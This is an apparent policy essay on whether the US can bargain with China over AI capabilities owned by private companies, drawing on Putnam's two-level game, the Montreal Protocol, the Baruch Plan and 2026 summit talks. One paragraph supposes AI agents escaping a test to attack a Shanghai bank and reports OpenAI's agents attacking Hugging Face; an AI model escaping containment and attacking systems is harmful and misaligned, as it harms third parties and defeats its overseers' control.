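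An outside laboratory could test the most important claim by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with several million of Claude's answers and one without, and measuring the difference. Anthropic would have to permit this and supply the answers. It could also let the laboratory examine the account records behind its accusations.

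## Whether a state can offer to share a lead it does not own

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead was 4.4 months in July, though Trump may have been thinking of unreleased models. He also spoke as if opening up were his decision. He could decide some parts of an American offer himself, but others would need one company, or all of them, to agree.

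### What an offer could contain

| What is offered | Who has it | How the US government could deliver it | Is one company's consent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer, and the cloud companies that run its models | Allow it, then buy accounts for the other country | Yes |
| Model weights | The developer | Buy a license, or take a copy under a new law and pay for it | Yes |
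| Training methods | The developer's researchers and its internal records | Pay the company to teach them | Yes, if its researchers cooperate |
| Computing power | Chipmakers and cloud companies | License the exports, or pay for time on servers | Yes, if that company has enough chips |
| Revenue | The developers and their investors | Tax it and spend the money, both by act of Congress | No consent needed |
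| Safety findings | The developers, and government testers for some models | Share its own results, and request or require the companies' findings | Yes, for that company's models |
| Restraint | Every company able to build or release the model | Pass a new law, or get all of them to agree | No |

Permission is the easiest thing for a state to offer, because it only has to lift a control. But permission has no effect if the company doesn't want to sell. Anthropic keeps Claude out of China under its own policy, so Claude would stay unavailable there even if the Commerce Department lifted every restriction. The buyer may not be interested either. Washington lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,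 Bessent says* (2026).

To deliver weights or methods, the government needs either the company's consent, which it may have to buy, or a legal way to compel the company. Compulsion is more plausible when the recipient is an ally. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries. A president could therefore try to use a priority order to get hosted access for the operators of Japan's power grid, but would find it much harder to argue that supplying China was part of America's defense. The June 2026 order on early testing lets officials share a new model with "trusted partners", but only after the developer has volunteered it.

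Methods for training AI models are hard to hand over even when the company is willing. In April 1952 AT&T ran a nine-day course, with a factory visit, for companies that had bought licenses to make transistors. The licensees could already read how the device worked, but they needed engineers to show them how to manufacture it.

The US government could share revenue from AI without the companies' consent, because Congress can tax it. A tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI now, because the company is losing money. A 1% tax on its sales would raise about $400 million a year if sales continued at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Congress might agree to spend that on helping poorer countries use AI, but it is hard to imagine a majority voting to send it to the Chinese government.

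An offer to share model weights also loses value quickly. If Chinese developers are four or five months behind, today's best American model would save them four or five months at most. If negotiations took half a year, they would already have a model as good by the time the weights arrived.

### Why restraint needs every company

Suppose five companies could each supply a certain model, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a government request. The government needs only one of them to agree in order to deliver the model to an ally, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. To promise that nobody will release the model, it needs all five to agree, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

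The 33% figure assumes that the companies decide independently. Some would probably agree to hold back only if the others did, so a government that got them all to answer together might do much better, though it would still have to persuade the most reluctant one.

A government's promise of restraint can be nearly worthless even if it covers most of the companies. If companies X and Y from the earlier example agree to hold back for a year but Z doesn't, a foreign developer can start distilling from Z's model in month 2, so the year of restraint the government promised lasts only two months.

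Companies in allied countries can also break the restraint, which is one attraction of Belfield's partnership of allied governments and companies. But each additional partner has to agree.

### The companies as parties to the negotiation

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and each government bargains at the other with the people at home whose approval or cooperation it needs. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

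Putnam counted informal kinds of approval as well as formal ones such as a Senate vote. In one of his examples, a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending, and the country's labor unions in effect reject the agreement by refusing to cooperate. AI companies could likewise reject an agreement by suing, working slowly or moving projects abroad.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are discussing a joint pause in training larger models. Beijing wants the pause to last at least 6 months, and the American president would accept up to 12, so they could agree on any length from 6 to 12 months. But if the American companies would go to court over anything longer than 4 months, and would probably win, no length is acceptable to all three. The government might then offer the companies federal land and electricity for data centers. If that persuaded them to accept up to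 8 months, a pause of 6 to 8 months would become possible.

Putnam pointed out that resistance at home can help a negotiator. The American side could say that its companies would never accept a pause longer than 8 months, and so get a shorter one than the president would have accepted on his own. Beijing would have reason to be skeptical, since an American negotiator might say this even if the companies were willing to pause for longer. It could also check the claim against the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress would make it harder to present Anthropic as the obstacle.

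Putnam also distinguished breaking a promise on purpose from failing to get it approved at home, which he called involuntary defection. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. With AI companies, the other side might not be able to tell which kind of failure had occurred. If the US government promised a pause and Meta kept training, Chinese officials could suspect that the government had quietly approved. American officials would have little ground to object to that suspicion if they had been calling the technology "ours".

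Beijing has to deal with companies at home too, though its officials can threaten them more freely.

### Promises that others can undo

Even if every company accepts an agreement, the other country has to ask how long it will last. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side must give something up now in return for a promise that the other side may later want to break or be unable to keep.

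A new president can undo a predecessor's promise. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Many Chinese specialists expect American policy toward China to change in a similar way. Minval Politika's *Китай готовится к завершению эпохи разрядки* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return once Trump leaves office, if not before. If Chinese negotiators believe that, they will concede little in return for an American promise that runs beyond January 2029.

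A court can also stop a president from carrying out an international commitment. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither the international ruling nor the president's instruction bound those courts, because Congress had passed no law to enforce the ruling. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. An AI agreement might fail in the same way if a president signed it and assumed that his signature bound the companies.

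A company can undo a government's promise without breaking the law. If an agreement limited the size of a training run, a developer could train several smaller models and combine them. It could also run the training through a subsidiary in a country that hadn't signed the agreement.

How much this matters depends on whether the state offers model weights or hosted access. Once China had a model's weights, nobody could take them back, so it would not need to trust Washington. Washington would have to trust China, which could restart a military project it had promised to stop in exchange and still keep the model. Hosted access protects the side that gives it, since the developer can close the account of a country that cheats. But foreign customers learned in June 2026 that an American official could cut them off when they had done nothing wrong.

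The two sides could reduce the problem by exchanging a little at a time, but this works better for things that keep their value than for AI models. A model that was the best in the world at the start of a two-year exchange would be of little use to either side by the last stage.

### How a treaty limited the makers of CFCs

Governments bind private companies by treaty all the time, so these difficulties may seem exaggerated. Airlines, banks and chemical manufacturers follow rules that states negotiated with one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a particularly good example because it made competing companies produce less of certain chemicals they owned and wanted to sell.

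The treaty covered chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Five American companies made them. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The Environmental Protection Agency already had authority over air pollution, and in August it gave each company an allowance to produce as much each year as it had in 1986, starting in July 1989. The treaty then called for cuts to 80% of the 1986 level from 1993 and to 50% from 1998. Every kilogram over the allowance counted as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $25,000, so one extra metric ton could cost a company $25 million.

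The government owned none of the factories and did not need the companies' consent. Its rule applied to every producer, including the most reluctant, as a promise of restraint requires. The example therefore shows that a state can offer restraint on behalf of an industry it doesn't own.

The Montreal Protocol also shows what a state needs to make commitments that bind private companies. Officials could measure CFCs in tons, and Congress had already given them the power to set limits. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer would have gained less by moving to one of them. DuPont, the largest producer, had supported an international limit since 1986 and expected to sell replacements for CFCs.

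An AI treaty could set allowances in computing operations instead of tons, and China's draft export rules already use such a measure to decide which models need a license. But officials would have to keep lowering the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. A ton of a given CFC, by contrast, did as much damage in 1998 as in 1989. Frontier developers also have no obvious safer product to sell instead.

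The Montreal Protocol's first limit on production took effect almost 22 months after the treaty was signed. A state could wait that long for a lasting limit on dangerous training runs, but not if it were bargaining with a lead of four or five months.

### The Baruch Plan and the AT&T decree

In 1946 the United States offered to share a technology it did own. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the country, presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto penalties for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, get rid of the ones it had, and tell the authority what it knew about atomic energy.

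Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then discuss controls. The Americans did not want to give up their bombs before inspectors had access to Soviet territory, and the Soviets did not want to admit inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

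Although the US government owned the technology, Congress still limited Truman's ability to share it. The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed during the talks, barred the government from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The offer was also worth less to Moscow than it seemed, because Soviet spies had already obtained much of the design. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A developer that can distill American models has a similar reason to offer little for the right to use them.

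Ten years after Baruch's speech, the government shared a technology it did not own. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949 to separate the telephone monopoly from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. AT&T settled in January 1956 under a court order called a consent decree. The company kept Western Electric but had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, including those on the transistor, without charging royalties. AT&T accepted because it would have lost more in a breakup.

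Washington could similarly offer to drop a lawsuit against an AI company in return for technology. But the AT&T lawsuit took seven years, and the decree was easier to carry out than a transfer of weights would be, because AT&T's patents were already public. A frontier developer would have to hand over secret weights, then new ones every few months to keep the recipient up to date.

The decree also confined AT&T mainly to telephone service and government work, which kept the company out of the computer market. IBM and others went on selling computers, so the decree did not hold back the industry.

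Owning the technology was thus neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing it. Baruch could offer American technology but needed Moscow to accept his terms, while the Justice Department needed only AT&T's agreement and asked no foreign government for anything in return. A government that wants to trade its companies' technology for Chinese restraint needs both its companies and China to agree.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

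Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent said at the time that the United States could hold the talks because it was ahead. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition.

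Bessent made a more specific proposal on September 20, when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested a way for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The two presidents agreed to the idea within a week.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying a new dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the Chinese release gave the same date and also mentioned the incident channel.

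The agreement left out most of the practical details. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. Two months later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

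The Korea Times took the November exchange to mean the presidents' next meeting, held in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said there that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the main result on AI, an agreement between the presidents that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses it.

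This understanding is fragile. It was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. In the days after Shenzhen, neither government seems to have announced any exchange of testing methods there.

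The details may still come, since Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

So far Washington has offered very little that belongs to the companies. The military promise covers its own armed forces, which a president can order to comply. Testing methods are partly the government's too, because its testing center, CAISI, designs its own tests. Washington has not offered weights, training methods or a limit on what American companies build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened control of computing power by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of two Chinese ministries.

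### What the companies would have to supply

American technology executives have had a presence at the summits. More than a dozen business leaders traveled to Beijing with Trump in May, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the September state banquet for Xi as "full of US tech titans". The dialogue's announced terms mention only the two countries, but the incident channel can't work well without the companies.

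An American developer's AI agents could escape from a test and start attacking a bank in Shanghai, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The developer would probably know before the US government did, and Washington couldn't warn Beijing until the company reported the attack. The company might hesitate, because an admission could lead to lawsuits and show competitors what its model can do. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department in June that it would report malicious activity, but it was only one company, and it was trying to get its models back on sale. Congress could make these warnings more dependable by requiring every developer to report serious incidents within a day, which would demand much less of developers than a pause in training.

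The US government also can't share everything it learns from testing. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI could describe its own tests to Chinese counterparts but might need a developer's permission to share details of how a particular model failed. CAISI would need to be careful about sharing its tests too, because a good set of hacking problems can help a developer train a model to hack.

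### OpenAI's proposal for a body that includes China

OpenAI has suggested going further than either government. On May 13, hours before Trump's meeting with Xi, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. He thought Washington could use its lead to set one up. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, he compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by connecting CAISI with AI safety institutes in other countries.

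In February, Lehane had described a narrower group. In Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, he wanted democratic countries to lead through a "nascent" network of national institutes that would gradually agree on standards. The newspaper contrasted these advisory bodies with the IAEA, which inspects sites under treaties. The IAEA can check privately owned nuclear plants because governments have agreed to admit its inspectors and can make the owners comply. A network of institutes that test models with the developers' consent would have no such authority.

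In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", and that could govern the developers themselves (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). He was offering access in return for restraint. OpenAI can provide access to its own models, but other developers would be restrained only if they agreed to it or a law required it.

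In Putnam's terms, Lehane and Altman announced that one important company would accept such an agreement. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic has also backed an international watchdog. Their support would make an agreement easier to get through Congress, but both companies would benefit from rules that their smaller competitors found expensive to follow. Mark Zuckerberg has not endorsed even a slowdown among American companies, so Meta might well refuse.

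The White House is currently a larger obstacle. It had already indicated it would reject worldwide governance of AI, and in Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, was slightly more open to talks. In Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, he said the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wants rogue actors to misuse AI, but that their need to protect themselves from each other would limit what they could achieve.

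In September, days before Altman briefed the UN Security Council, OpenAI again called on Washington to lead global standards for frontier AI and self-improving AI, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI would not need a global body to share hosted access with China. OpenAI itself blocked Chinese users from its API in 2024, and it could let them back in unless the Commerce Department told it not to.
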